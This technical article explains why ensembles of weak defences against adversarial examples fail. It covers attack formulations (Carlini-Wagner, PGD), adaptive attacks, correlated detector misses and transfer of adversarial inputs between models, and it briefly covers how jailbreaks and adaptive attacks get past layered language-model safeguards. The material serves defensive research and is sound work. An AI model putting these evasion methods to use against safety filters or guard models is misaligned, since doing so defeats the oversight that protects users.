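# Why ensembles of weak defences against adversarial examples fail

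## Adversarial examples, weak defences and the ways of combining them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered photographs so faintly that a viewer could hardly see the difference, and the image classifier AlexNet classified every altered picture they displayed as an ostrich. Random noise does much less harm. A network still classified about half of the handwritten digits correctly when random noise made them hard to read, but a deliberate change roughly a sixteenth as strong made it wrong every time. Researchers later found the same weakness in speech recognition, malware detection and language models. Someone attacking a language model uses text to try to get an answer the model should refuse (a jailbreak)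 or to turn the system against its own user (a prompt injection).

Researchers have proposed many defences. Some are meant to classify the altered input correctly, while others, called detectors, reject inputs they classify as adversarial. Most have turned out to be weak, meaning that they stop attacks made without knowledge of the defence but give little protection against an attacker who has studied it. Because strong defences are scarce, a natural approach is to combine several weak ones into an ensemble, which turns its members' outputs into one decision.

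### Measuring the change

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, a list of pixel values between 0 and 1) and returns a label. The attacker looks for a nearby input x′ that gets a different label. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong label the attacker chose beforehand, such as "speed-limit sign" for an image of a stop sign.

Distortion measures how far an adversarial example is from the original image. Under the L2 norm, it is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. Under the L-infinity norm, it is the largest change to any single pixel. For example, MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits in grey images of 28 by 28 pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker shifts each of the 784 pixels by 0.1, the L-infinity distortion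 is 0.1 and the L2 distortion is 2.8. If the attacker only turns one black pixel white, both are 1. Distortions can therefore be compared only within one norm, and really only within one dataset. The other common dataset here is CIFAR-10, which contains small colour pictures of ten kinds of object. Neither norm matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

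The last layer of a classification network produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows every parameter of the model and the defence, and can compute gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel would change any output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, which may include a score for every class or only the final answer. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) treats these two cases as separate levels of access. A grey-box attacker knows the defence's design and training method but not the trained parameters.

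Attackers also differ in whether they take the defence into account. A static attacker does not know about the defence or ignores it, even if he can read every parameter of the classifier it protects. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested a defence that blurs each image before classifying it, by replacing every pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 square around it. Under a static attack, the blur made 80% of the adversarial examples ineffective. But blurring an image this way is the same operation as adding a layer to the front of the network, so Carlini and Wagner attacked the blur and the classifier together as a single network. The average distortion they needed was no larger than with no defence.

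*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) bases its case for adaptive testing on Kerckhoffs' principle, which says that a system must remain secure even when the attacker knows how it works. The defender may keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, provided it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. The paper treats withstanding an attacker who doesn't know about the defence as a bare minimum.

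*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences whose inventors tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen defences they chose from recent conferences. Work on language models then went back to testing defences against fixed lists of old attack prompts and generic attacks. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues bypassed twelve such defences with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

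### Two basic attacks

Nearly every attack on an image classifier in this literature builds on one of two procedures. They differ in what they hold fixed.

The first looks for the smallest change that works. Szegedy and colleagues had already posed the problem that way: minimise the distortion, subject to the label being t and every pixel staying between 0 and 1. The trouble is the condition on the label. A label jumps from one class to another and offers no slope for gradient descent to follow. Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition with a penalty, and their attack solves

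minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

where

ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first term is the squared L2 distortion. In the second, Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i, and the inner maximum is the largest logit among the classes other than the target. The difference is how far that logit exceeds the target's. Suppose the attacker wants "dog", which has a logit of 4, and the highest other logit is 7, for "cat". The difference is 3, and the attacker uses gradient descent to shrink it towards 0, where the two classes are tied, while keeping the picture close to the original.

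The number κ (kappa) sets how far past that point the attack goes. With κ = 0, the penalty stops falling as soon as "dog" draws level, so the attack produces a picture that only just crosses the boundary. With κ = 5, the penalty keeps falling until "dog" leads by 5. This produces a high-confidence adversarial example, which needs more distortion but is more likely to fool a second model that the attacker did not use to make it.

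The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. If c is too small, the distance term dominates and the label never changes, while too large a value puts so much weight on reaching the target class that the result ends up further from the original than necessary. In a test on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but with needlessly large changes. They choose c by binary search, with up to 10,000 descent steps in each of twenty rounds.

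Attacks on ensembles often depend on choices like the use of logits here. Probabilities are almost flat near the original image and steep near the boundary. For one penalty built on them, the gradient grew from about 2⁻²⁰ at the starting image to about 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c suits both. Logits vary far less, so one value can work throughout. To keep pixels valid, the attack writes each of them as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searches over w. It also starts from several random points near the original, because gradient descent can get stuck.

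The second procedure, projected gradient descent or PGD, fixes the permitted distortion and looks for the worst input within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard. The permitted inputs form a "ball" around x; under the L-infinity norm this simply means that no pixel may move by more than some limit ε. The attack climbs the loss L, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label y little probability:

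xₙ₊₁ = Proj( xₙ + α · sign(∇L(xₙ, y)) )

The attack starts at a random point in the ball. In each iteration, it moves every pixel by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss, using only the sign of the gradient ∇L. Proj then clips any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to within that limit. On CIFAR-10, a typical ε is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps of brightness in each colour channel. Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks at that limit generally converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations.

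Mądry and colleagues tested whether a better starting point could lead PGD to an input with much higher loss. They restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of five images, and the final losses fell in a narrow band with no outliers. They took this as evidence that PGD finds about the worst input that any gradient-based attack can find. That is plausible for the networks they studied, but the conclusion fails where a defence makes the gradients useless while the adversarial examples remain, an effect known as gradient masking.

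The results of the two attacks are also measured differently. The Carlini–Wagner attack nearly always succeeds when allowed enough distortion, so the informative figure is the average distortion it needed. PGD keeps the distortion fixed, so its results are given as the attack success rate or as robust accuracy, the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly. Mądry and colleagues also trained networks on PGD examples, a method called adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 network reached a robust accuracy of 46% against their strongest white-box attack, which was a real gain for a single model but far from a solution.

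### Four ways to combine, and the hope behind them

The strictest way to combine several defences is a veto, in which the system rejects an input if any one detector flags it. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, built such a system from three detectors published by separate groups. It rejected an input if the highest of the three detector scores was above zero. A veto also rejects every clean input that any one detector wrongly flags.

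Members can also vote, or the system can average their scores. In Abbasi and Gagné's "specialists+1" defence, one classifier handles all the classes and each specialist handles a subset, chosen according to which classes adversarial examples tend to confuse. For ten digits that makes 21 classifiers, and disagreement among them suggests that an input may be adversarial. An attacker can defeat a plain majority vote by fooling just over half the members.

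A third possibility is to choose a member at random for each input, so that the attacker cannot know in advance which one will be used. Dropout does something similar inside a single network by switching off a random set of units on each pass, so that each pass behaves like a slightly different model. One of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested in 2017 measures how much the outputs vary between such passes. Kerckhoffs' principle allows a defence to keep its random choices secret, as long as it does not depend on keeping their probabilities secret too.

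Defences for language models are usually combined as a sequence of filters. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, describe a typical sequence: a filter on the prompt, a guard model that classifies prompts or answers as harmful, sometimes a probe that reads the main model's internal activations, and sometimes an intervention while the model is producing its answer. If every stage can block, the sequence works much like a veto, except that a stage that rewrites the prompt changes what the next stage receives. One form can also contain another. For example, one of the seven safeguards in the stack they test queries the model on four copies of the prompt, with a tenth of the characters swapped, and takes a vote.

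People combine weak defences in the hope that each will catch attacks that the others miss. The clearest example is feature squeezing, a defence by Xu, Evans and Qi. It classifies the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version, and flags the image if the results differ too much. Reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few, so an attack that evades one should be caught by the other. Alotaibi and Ahmed give much the same reason for layering safeguards on language models: "if one detector misses, another may catch".

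If two detectors each miss 10% of adversarial inputs and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1%, and three such detectors miss only 0.1%. If they all miss the same inputs, the rate stays at 10% however many detectors there are. So combining defences helps to the extent that they fail on different inputs, and defences that look different may still fail on the same ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask anyone who combines defences to argue why the combination is useful. The calculation also assumes that adversarial inputs arrive by chance, but an adaptive attacker searches for inputs that every detector misses.

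In 2017 He, Wei, Chen, Carlini and Song tested whether a combined defence is significantly stronger than each of its components. They attacked the combination and its components with the same optimisation method and compared the distortion needed to fool each. The natural comparison is with the strongest component, because if letting the others reject inputs makes the defence no stronger, they only add false alarms. He and colleagues say they were the first to investigate this systematically, and they found that none of the three combinations they tried was significantly stronger than its strongest component.

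## Why several defences need not cost the attacker several times as much

Multiplying the miss rates of several detectors gives the rate at which all of them miss only if their misses are independent. Engineers who build redundant systems had learned to distrust that assumption long before anyone discussed adversarial examples. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied this lesson from software reliability to computer security. To make critical software safer, separate teams had written versions of the same program to run side by side. If two versions each fail once in a thousand demands and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million. In experiments the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, and Littlewood and Strigini call claims of independence "rarely (if ever) correct". The combined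 systems were still much more reliable, on average, than single versions.

### Misses that coincide

Suppose two detectors examine the same input, and let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of attacks that each one misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact rate at which both miss:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

The product p₁p₂ is the joint miss rate under independence, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two detectors' misses. It is 0 if they miss independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same inputs. When both miss rates are 10%, the square root is 0.09. With ρ = 0 the joint rate is 1%, and with ρ = 0.6 it is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, or 6.4%. The second detector still helps, because it cuts the misses from 10% to 6.4%. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, a second layer helps whenever it stops anything that the first lets through. But multiplying the two rates would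 predict less than a sixth of the attacks that actually get past both detectors.

Detectors can miss the same attacks even if they share no code and no data. Littlewood and Strigini show why, using intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for hostile activity. Let θ_A(x) be the probability that detector A misses a particular attack x, and θ_B(x) the same for detector B. Assume that on any one attack the two miss independently. Averaged over all attacks, the joint rate is nevertheless

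P(both miss) = Q_A · Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where Q_A and Q_B are the average miss rates. The covariance is positive if the attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. For example, suppose each detector always catches four-fifths of all attacks and misses the remaining fifth half the time, so that each misses 10% overall. If the hard fifth is the same for both, they jointly miss a quarter of it, which is 5% of all attacks and five times the product. If the hard fifths do not overlap, the detectors never miss together. In some of the software experiments, the covariance was so large that it dwarfed the product.

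Both formulas require miss rates measured on the same inputs, which the usual experiment doesn't supply. In the version Alotaibi and Ahmed describe for language models, researchers attack each safeguard separately, with prompts optimised for that safeguard, and then compare which harmful requests got through. Two safeguards may both fail on the same request even though each would have caught the prompt that beat the other. The comparison can also fail to reveal a request for which a single prompt would beat both. It therefore puts no limit on the joint miss rate for a single prompt and doesn't predict how an attacker will fare against the combined system.

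### An attacker who chooses the input

These rates are all averages over a mixture of attacks that the attacker controls. In the example where the same fifth of attacks is hard for both detectors to catch, an attacker who works out which attacks those are will send only them. The joint miss rate then rises from 5% to 25%, although neither detector has changed. If each attempt independently has this 25% chance of evading both detectors, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 94% of the time.

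Littlewood and Strigini defend using probability to describe even deliberate attacks, because a system's owner can't know when the next new attack will come or what form it will take. They add that this changes once intruders find a hole, which they may then exploit intensively. An attacker who optimises an adversarial example is searching for such a hole, and needs to find only one among the enormous number of inputs within the distortion limit.

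The extra effort that redundancy demands of an attacker depends on how much work he has to repeat. Littlewood and Strigini compare two ways of breaking into a group of N servers. If each server has its own well-chosen password, the attacker needs about N times the effort of breaking into one. If he finds a defect that opens a back door in all of them, the additional servers add almost no effort. Attacks with adversarial examples usually fall between the two, because the attacker makes a single input, and a change that helps against one member of the ensemble may also help against the others.

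### The geometry of joint evasion

Two idealised defences with flat boundaries show how the costs combine. Let δ be the change the attacker makes to an image. Each defence i has a margin mᵢ, the shortest L2 distance the image must move to evade it, and a normal nᵢ, an arrow of length 1 in the direction of that shortest move. The attacker evades defence i if

nᵢ · δ ≥ mᵢ

where the product on the left measures how far δ reaches in the direction nᵢ. He wants the shortest δ that meets this condition for both defences.

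If both margins equal m and the angle between the normals is θ, adding the two conditions gives (n₁ + n₂) · δ ≥ 2m. The sum n₁ + n₂ has length 2cos(θ/2), so δ can't be shorter than m/cos(θ/2). A change of that length pointing midway between the normals meets both conditions, so it is the smallest change that evades both defences.

| Angle between the normals | Cost of evading both |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 m |
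| 60° | 1.15 m |
| 90° | 1.41 m |
| 120° | 2.00 m |
| 150° | 3.86 m |
| 180° | impossible |

Evading both defences takes a perturbation twice as large as evading one only when the directions that evade them are 120° apart. At that angle, each step straight towards evading one defence takes the attacker half a step back from evading the other. Unrelated defences will rarely be so opposed by accident. In a space of 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, the angle between two random directions is nearly always within about six degrees of a right angle. Evading two unrelated defences would thus take a perturbation about 1.41 times as large as evading one. Some researchers therefore train the members of an ensemble to have opposed gradients.

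If the margins differ, the weaker defence may add no protection. The smallest change that evades the stronger defence moves the image m₁ along that defence's normal. This also moves the image m₁cos θ along the other normal, so it evades the weaker defence too if m₂ ≤ m₁cos θ. When the normals are 60° apart, any defence with at most half the stronger one's margin is therefore redundant. At 90°, a defence with half the margin increases the size of the required change by only 12%.

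Adding more defences brings diminishing returns. Against k defences with equal margins m and mutually perpendicular normals, the attacker has to move m in each of k perpendicular directions, which by Pythagoras' theorem is a total distance of m√k. Four such defences double the distance needed to defeat one, and a hundred multiply it by ten.

Real boundaries curve, so the angle between them changes from place to place. Two defences that oppose each other exactly at the original image may no longer do so after a small step sideways, and the attacker may find inputs in another direction that evade both with less distortion. Curvature can also favour the defender. The inputs that evade each member may lie in small pockets that don't meet anywhere within the distortion limit, or that meet where gradient descent fails to find them. If the members are detectors, the attacker also has to fool the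 classifier they protect, which adds one more boundary. The flat case illustrates how the distortions needed to evade each member combine, but it can't predict how much distortion a real ensemble will require.

### Distortion, features and spam

The result also depends on how one measures the size of the attacker's perturbation. Suppose k defences each examine a separate set of pixels, and evading any one of them requires a perturbation of size m. Under the L2 norm, evading all of them again requires m√k, whatever the shape of the boundaries. Under the L-infinity norm, which counts only the largest change to any pixel, the required size stays at m. If size is the number of pixels changed, it rises to k·m.

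In *Multiple Classifier Systems for Adversarial Classification Tasks* (2009), Biggio, Fumera and Roli defined a classifier's "hardness of evasion" as the smallest number of features an attacker has to change, averaged over attacks. Each feature is the result of a yes-or-no test, such as whether an email contains a suspicious word. They compared a single classifier that counts positive tests with an ensemble that divides the tests among its members, any of which can flag a message alone.

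Suppose a spam message triggers nine tests, and a single classifier flags any message that triggers at least eight. The spammer has to avoid triggering two of them. If the nine tests are instead divided equally among the three members of an ensemble, and a message is flagged when it triggers two tests in any one member, the spammer has to avoid two tests in each member, or six in all. But a legitimate message that triggers two tests in one member is now flagged too. Biggio and colleagues found the same trade-off in their calculations with 300 features and two to five members. The ensembles were harder to evade but less accurate when nobody was attacking.

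Biggio and colleagues then tried the design on SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter that runs several hundred such tests, and reported the results in *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems* (2009). When the attacker could silence one test per message, the single classifier missed about 70% of the spam. Ensembles of three and eleven members missed between 35% and 45%, while flagging slightly more legitimate mail. This is a real gain, but even against eleven members the spammer had to silence at most about twice as many tests on average. They also changed the test results directly, without rewriting any emails, and assumed that every test was equally easy to silence. Their results don't conflict with those of He and colleagues, because they compared ensembles with one classifier using all the features, while He and colleagues compared each combination with its own components.

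In another experiment in the same work, Biggio and colleagues added SpamAssassin's tests in six batches. After each addition, the attacker first reused the changes that had worked best against the previous version of the filter, then adapted to the new one. In the later rounds, the new tests caught most of the spam fitted to the older filter. Adapting let the attacker get more spam through, but this gain shrank as the number of tests grew, because some messages were no longer worth changing. New detectors can therefore help against an attacker who is one version behind, even if they help much less against one who has adapted.

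A year later, in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments* (2010), the same researchers wrote that the claim that an attacker must evade more than one classifier "remains questionable". They noted that their earlier evidence covered only ensembles in which any member could flag a message. A linear spam filter gives each word a weight, and if a few words have most of the weight, the spammer only has to change those. The researchers therefore looked at whether averaging many filters might spread the weight more evenly. They tested two ways of making the filters differ: bagging, which trains each on a random resample of the emails, and the random subspace method, which gives each a random subset of the words.

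Against an attacker with complete knowledge, bagging made both tested kinds of text filter more robust. The random subspace method helped one kind slightly, if it combined enough filters, and never helped the other. With enough altered words, all the spam got past every filter. An average of linear filters is also a linear filter, so any gain came from more even weights, and the attacker still had only one boundary to cross.

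### Vetoes, votes and averages

Evading a veto always takes at least as much distortion as evading its strongest member, whatever the shape of the boundaries and whichever norm one uses. An input that gets past the veto must evade every member, so the set of such inputs lies inside the set that evades any one member. The nearest point of a smaller set can't be nearer than the nearest point of a larger set that contains it. This is only a lower limit, and evading the three-detector veto of He and colleagues took hardly more distortion than that.

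Majority voting has no such guarantee. For example, three detectors might have normals at right angles, two with a margin of 1 and one with a margin of 10. The attacker needs only two votes, so he can evade the two weak detectors with a perturbation of size 1.41, whereas the strong detector alone would have required one of size 10. In general, a majority vote among an odd number of members guarantees only that the attacker needs a perturbation as large as the one that fools the median member, because any majority includes at least one member no weaker than the median. If the members are classifiers, those he fools must also agree on the same wrong label, which makes the attack somewhat harder.

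Averaging the members' scores can be weaker still, because one extreme score may outweigh all the others. Researchers met this problem in systems that identify people by several biometric traits, such as face and fingerprint, and merge the scores. Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010), in *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, dispute the common claim that an intruder would have to defeat every part. They argue that more traits also mean more points to attack, and that defeating some of them may be enough. Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues cite earlier work in which an impostor got in by forging a single trait, although those results assumed a perfect copy. A simulation study, *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011), found that combined systems were generally, but not always, more robust than single ones.

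### The price in false alarms

If the three detectors in a veto each flag 5% of clean inputs independently, all three accept a clean input with probability 0.95³, or 85.7%, so the system rejects 14.3% of clean inputs. If they all flag the same clean inputs, the system rejects only 5%. Independence therefore helps the defender catch attacks but raises the false alarm rate.

False alarms matter most where attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 inputs are attacks, and that each detector misses 10% of attacks and wrongly rejects 5% of clean inputs. Even if the detectors' errors are independent, going from one detector to three catches about ten more attacks and rejects about 9,250 more clean inputs.

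A designer who can't accept the extra false alarms will make each detector less sensitive. To bring the total back to 5%, each of the three may flag only 1.7% of clean inputs. Biggio and colleagues made a similar adjustment in their SpamAssassin experiment, penalising false alarms ten times as heavily when training the ensemble's members as when training the single classifier. Less sensitive detectors usually have smaller margins, and the guarantee for a veto applies only to the members at the sensitivity they actually run at. A veto of three such detectors can therefore be easier to evade than the best of them running alone at 5%.

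Littlewood and Strigini warn that the two detectors with the lowest miss rates are not necessarily the best pair. They recommend measuring miss rates separately for each type of attack, because the share of a given type that both detectors miss can't exceed the share that the better one misses alone. Suppose detector A misses 2% of one type and 30% of another, while detector B misses 30% of the first and 2% of the second. Each misses 16% of an even mixture, but together they miss at most 2% of either type, however strongly their misses are correlated. An attacker who only switches between the two types can't push the joint miss rate above 2%. That limit no longer holds if the attacker searches within one type for inputs that both detectors miss.

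## Transfer: one input that fools several defences

An adversarial example made to fool one model or defence transfers if it also fools another. With flat boundaries, this happens when the change that evades the first defence also moves the input far enough along the normal to the second defence's boundary to cross it. Transfer weakens an ensemble because it brings the size of the change needed to evade every member closer to that needed to evade the strongest member alone. It can also let an attacker who knows only one member evade others he has never studied.

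### Measuring transfer

In a transfer experiment, the attacker optimises examples against one model, the source, and then tests them unchanged on another, the target. The transfer rate is the share that fools the target, but papers calculate it differently. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) divides by only the examples that fool the source and whose original images both models classified correctly. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides by all the examples the attack produced. Suppose an attack alters 1,000 images that both models classified correctly. 500 of the altered images fool the source, and 400 of those also fool the target. If none of the other 500 fool the target, the first method gives a rate of 80% and the second gives 40%. The second is closer to an attacker's real chance of success, because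 the first isolates transfer by leaving out examples that failed against the source.

An adversarial input fools a detector when the detector accepts it. Targeted transfer between classifiers is harder than untargeted transfer because both models must give the same wrong label.

### Three detectors on CIFAR-10

He and colleagues measured transfer between the three detectors in their veto, which all protect the same CIFAR-10 classifier. Gong's detector is a separate network that learns to tell original images from adversarial ones. Metzen's works similarly, but reads the activations of the classifier's inner layers instead of the image. Feinman's reads the last hidden layer and flags an input if its activations lie where those of ordinary images are sparse. He and colleagues optimised examples against each detector alone and then tried them on the other two:

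| Examples made against | Fool Gong's | Fool Metzen's | Fool Feinman's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

These rates limit how often such an attacker could beat the veto. Of the examples made against Metzen's detector, 49% fail against Gong's and 8% against Feinman's. Between 49% and 57% therefore fail against at least one of the two, so an attacker who knew only about Metzen's detector would have got past all three between 43% and 51% of the time. An attacker who knew only about Gong's would have succeeded between 39% and 43% of the time, and one who knew only about Feinman's at most 18%.

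In the table, examples made against either of the other detectors nearly always fool Feinman's, but examples made against Feinman's seldom fool the others. Unequal margins would produce this pattern. With flat boundaries, normals 60° apart and margins of 3 and 1, the smallest change that evades the stronger defence also evades the weaker one, but the smallest change that evades the weaker one moves the image only 0.5 towards the stronger one's boundary. On this reading, Feinman's detector is the weak member and adds little to the veto. It catches only 8% of the examples that beat Metzen's, whereas Metzen's catches 82% of those that beat Feinman's. He and colleagues don't report how much distortion it takes to fool each detector on its own, so this explanation is a guess.

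They also give no rate for ordinary adversarial examples, which are made to fool only the classifier. If Feinman's detector misses most of those too, the 92% and 96% show that it is easy to fool, not that it shares a particular weakness with the other two. With at most 100 test images, the difference between 51% and 43% could easily be chance, but the difference between 96% and 21% could not.

The table also doesn't prove that transfer is why the ensemble failed. He and colleagues present transfer as a hypothesis, writing that it "may provide one reason" why ensembles are ineffective. An attacker who knows all three detectors can optimise against all of them at once, without relying on transfer. He and colleagues' joint attack succeeded this way, even though about four-fifths of the examples made against Feinman's detector failed against each of the others.

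### Why the same input fools different models

The oldest explanation is that models trained on the same task behave like similar linear classifiers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts with how small changes add up in a linear model. If the weights on 784 pixels average 0.05 in size, moving every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that makes an error more likely shifts the score by 3.9. Any change that roughly follows the gradient will work if it is large enough, so adversarial examples fill wide regions instead of scattered pockets. Two models with similar weights will therefore be wrong in much the same regions.

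Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by making adversarial examples against a deep MNIST network and running them through softmax regression, a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, the linear one predicted the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, against about 11% expected from picking among the nine wrong digits at random. A very different network, whose units respond only to inputs near particular points, matched the deep network's digit in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues concede that their hypothesis doesn't explain every mistake that transfers.

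Later measurements contradict part of this account. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how a network's output changes along a straight line from an image to its adversarial version. The line crossed many separate linear pieces, significantly more than a line in a random direction did. So the network is not linear over that distance, although Goodfellow and colleagues had assumed it was. But transfer doesn't strictly need linearity, because two bumpy functions can still slope the same way overall.

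Tramèr and colleagues measured the size of the shared regions by counting how many mutually perpendicular changes, all within one L2 limit, would fool a model. Let α be the smallest cosine with the gradient at which a change of that size still works. The squared cosines between perpendicular directions and the gradient add up to at most 1, so there can be at most 1/α² such directions. If α is 0.15, for example, there can be at most 44.

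In experiments on two fully connected MNIST networks, an average of 44 directions fooled the source network, and 25 of these also fooled the target. Random combinations of these directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%. With two convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, 15 directions fooled the source and only 2 of these also fooled the target. The distortion limit was also generous, at an L2 distance of 5, about three times the average distance to the boundary in the direction of the attack.

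They also measured how far apart the boundaries of two models lie. In the adversarial direction, the source's boundary was on average 1.64 from a test image, and the boundaries of the two networks were only 0.32 apart. An attacker who goes about 20% further than he needs to fool the source will therefore usually fool both. When the target had been through adversarial training, the gap grew to 0.63, still too small to stop transfer at their limit. The gaps were much larger for examples made against a support vector machine, an older type of classifier.

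One of their attacks uses no source model. To disguise a 3 as a 7, it adds a faint copy of the difference between the average 7 and the average 3. At an L2 distortion of 4, this cut the accuracy of a linear model from 98.2% to 39% and of a fully connected network from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network's accuracy fell less, from 99.9% to 76%. On a set of Android apps, changing an average of fewer than 10 of 1,000 features reduced a neural network's accuracy at spotting malware from over 94% to 72%. At least some of what makes examples transfer must therefore lie in the data and affect every model trained on them.

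Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, developed this into a general explanation. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change δ to each image:

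E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A feature can be predictive but fragile, and ordinary training still rewards a model for using it. If such features are common in the data, separately trained models will pick up similar ones, and an attacker who flips them for one model will flip them for others.

Their main experiment tested whether adversarial changes contain predictive information. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to another class, and then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, every new label looked wrong. When they chose the new class at random, a network trained on this set classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Chance would be 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. In a harder version, they always relabelled a given class as the same other class. The features a person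 can see then consistently indicated the wrong answer, but the network still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly.

The evidence on transfer itself is thinner. Ilyas and colleagues made the relabelled images with a standard network called ResNet-50, then trained five types of network on them. The types that learned most from these images were also those most often fooled by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. That fits the theory, but it is a correlation over five points. Ilyas and colleagues also cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that don't transfer and found that a model couldn't learn a good classifier from them. They take this as support, since examples without fragile features shouldn't transfer, but acknowledge it also shows that fragile features are not the only source of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions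 the sharp division between fragile and robust features, arguing that both rest on the same underlying patterns.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, ask when an example will transfer, whatever the models have learned. If the attacker moves an L2 distance ε along the source's gradient, the target's loss rises by approximately

ε · ‖∇L_target‖ · cos θ

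where θ is the angle between the gradients of the source and the target. Transfer therefore improves if the target's loss is steep and if the two gradients point the same way. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, how irregular the source's loss is. An attack on a bumpy loss can climb a peak that exists only in that one model, and may fail even against the same type of model trained on different data. Simple models have smoother losses and so tend to be better sources. They report that these factors held for digits, Android malware and faces, with classifiers ranging from logistic regression to deep networks.

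These accounts mostly fit together. Fragile features in the data would explain why gradients align, and aligned gradients would make the models' failure regions overlap. But overlap and the angle between two gradients at a given image are the same in both directions, so neither can explain on its own why 92% of examples transfer from Metzen's detector to Feinman's and only 18% transfer the other way. Steepness can explain the difference because it depends only on the target, which changes with the direction of transfer.

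Adversarial examples don't always transfer between models trained on the same task. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then marked two central pixels in every image, so that the pixels had opposite signs in a 3 and equal signs in a 7. A linear model can't use this difference, but the quadratic model relied on it. An ordinary attack still fooled the linear model, and changing the signs of the two pixels fooled the quadratic one, but neither change worked on the other model. An attacker could still fool both by making the two changes to the same image. If the changes are perpendicular and of equal size, the combined L2 distortion is only 41% larger than that of either change alone.

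### How attackers make examples transfer

The simplest way to make an adversarial example transfer is to push it further past the source model's decision boundary, for instance with a larger κ in the Carlini–Wagner attack. Demontis and colleagues say it is widely acknowledged that high-confidence examples transfer better, so they use the whole permitted distortion instead of looking for the smallest change that works. The gap of 0.32 between the two MNIST networks suggests that a small overshoot may be enough.

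Attackers can also optimise against several source models at once by adding up their losses and following the combined gradient, a method Yanpei Liu and colleagues proposed in 2016. Like an ensemble defence, this method relies on combining different models, but here the variety helps the attacker, because an example that fools many different models is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one.

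A simple model suggests how many sources are worth using. Suppose every model's gradient, scaled to length 1, consists of a part that all models share and a private part, and that the private parts are perpendicular to the shared part and to each other. Let c be the cosine between the gradients of any two models. Averaging over k sources preserves the shared part and shrinks the private ones, so the cosine between the average and the gradient of an unseen target is

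c / √( c + (1 − c)/k )

With c = 0.25, this is 0.25 for one source, 0.38 for four and 0.44 for ten, and it never exceeds 0.5. If the target has a flat boundary at distance m, the attacker needs a change of 4m with one source, about 2.6m with four and 2.3m with ten, approaching 2m as the number of sources grows. The first few sources therefore bring most of the benefit. Adding sources would help less if they resembled each other more than they resembled the target.

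When the members of an ensemble are very similar, adversarial examples made against one member may fool the ensemble almost as often as examples made against all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seeds, then attacked them by moving each pixel by up to a quarter of its range. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% on examples made against all twelve networks and 87.9% on examples made against just one.

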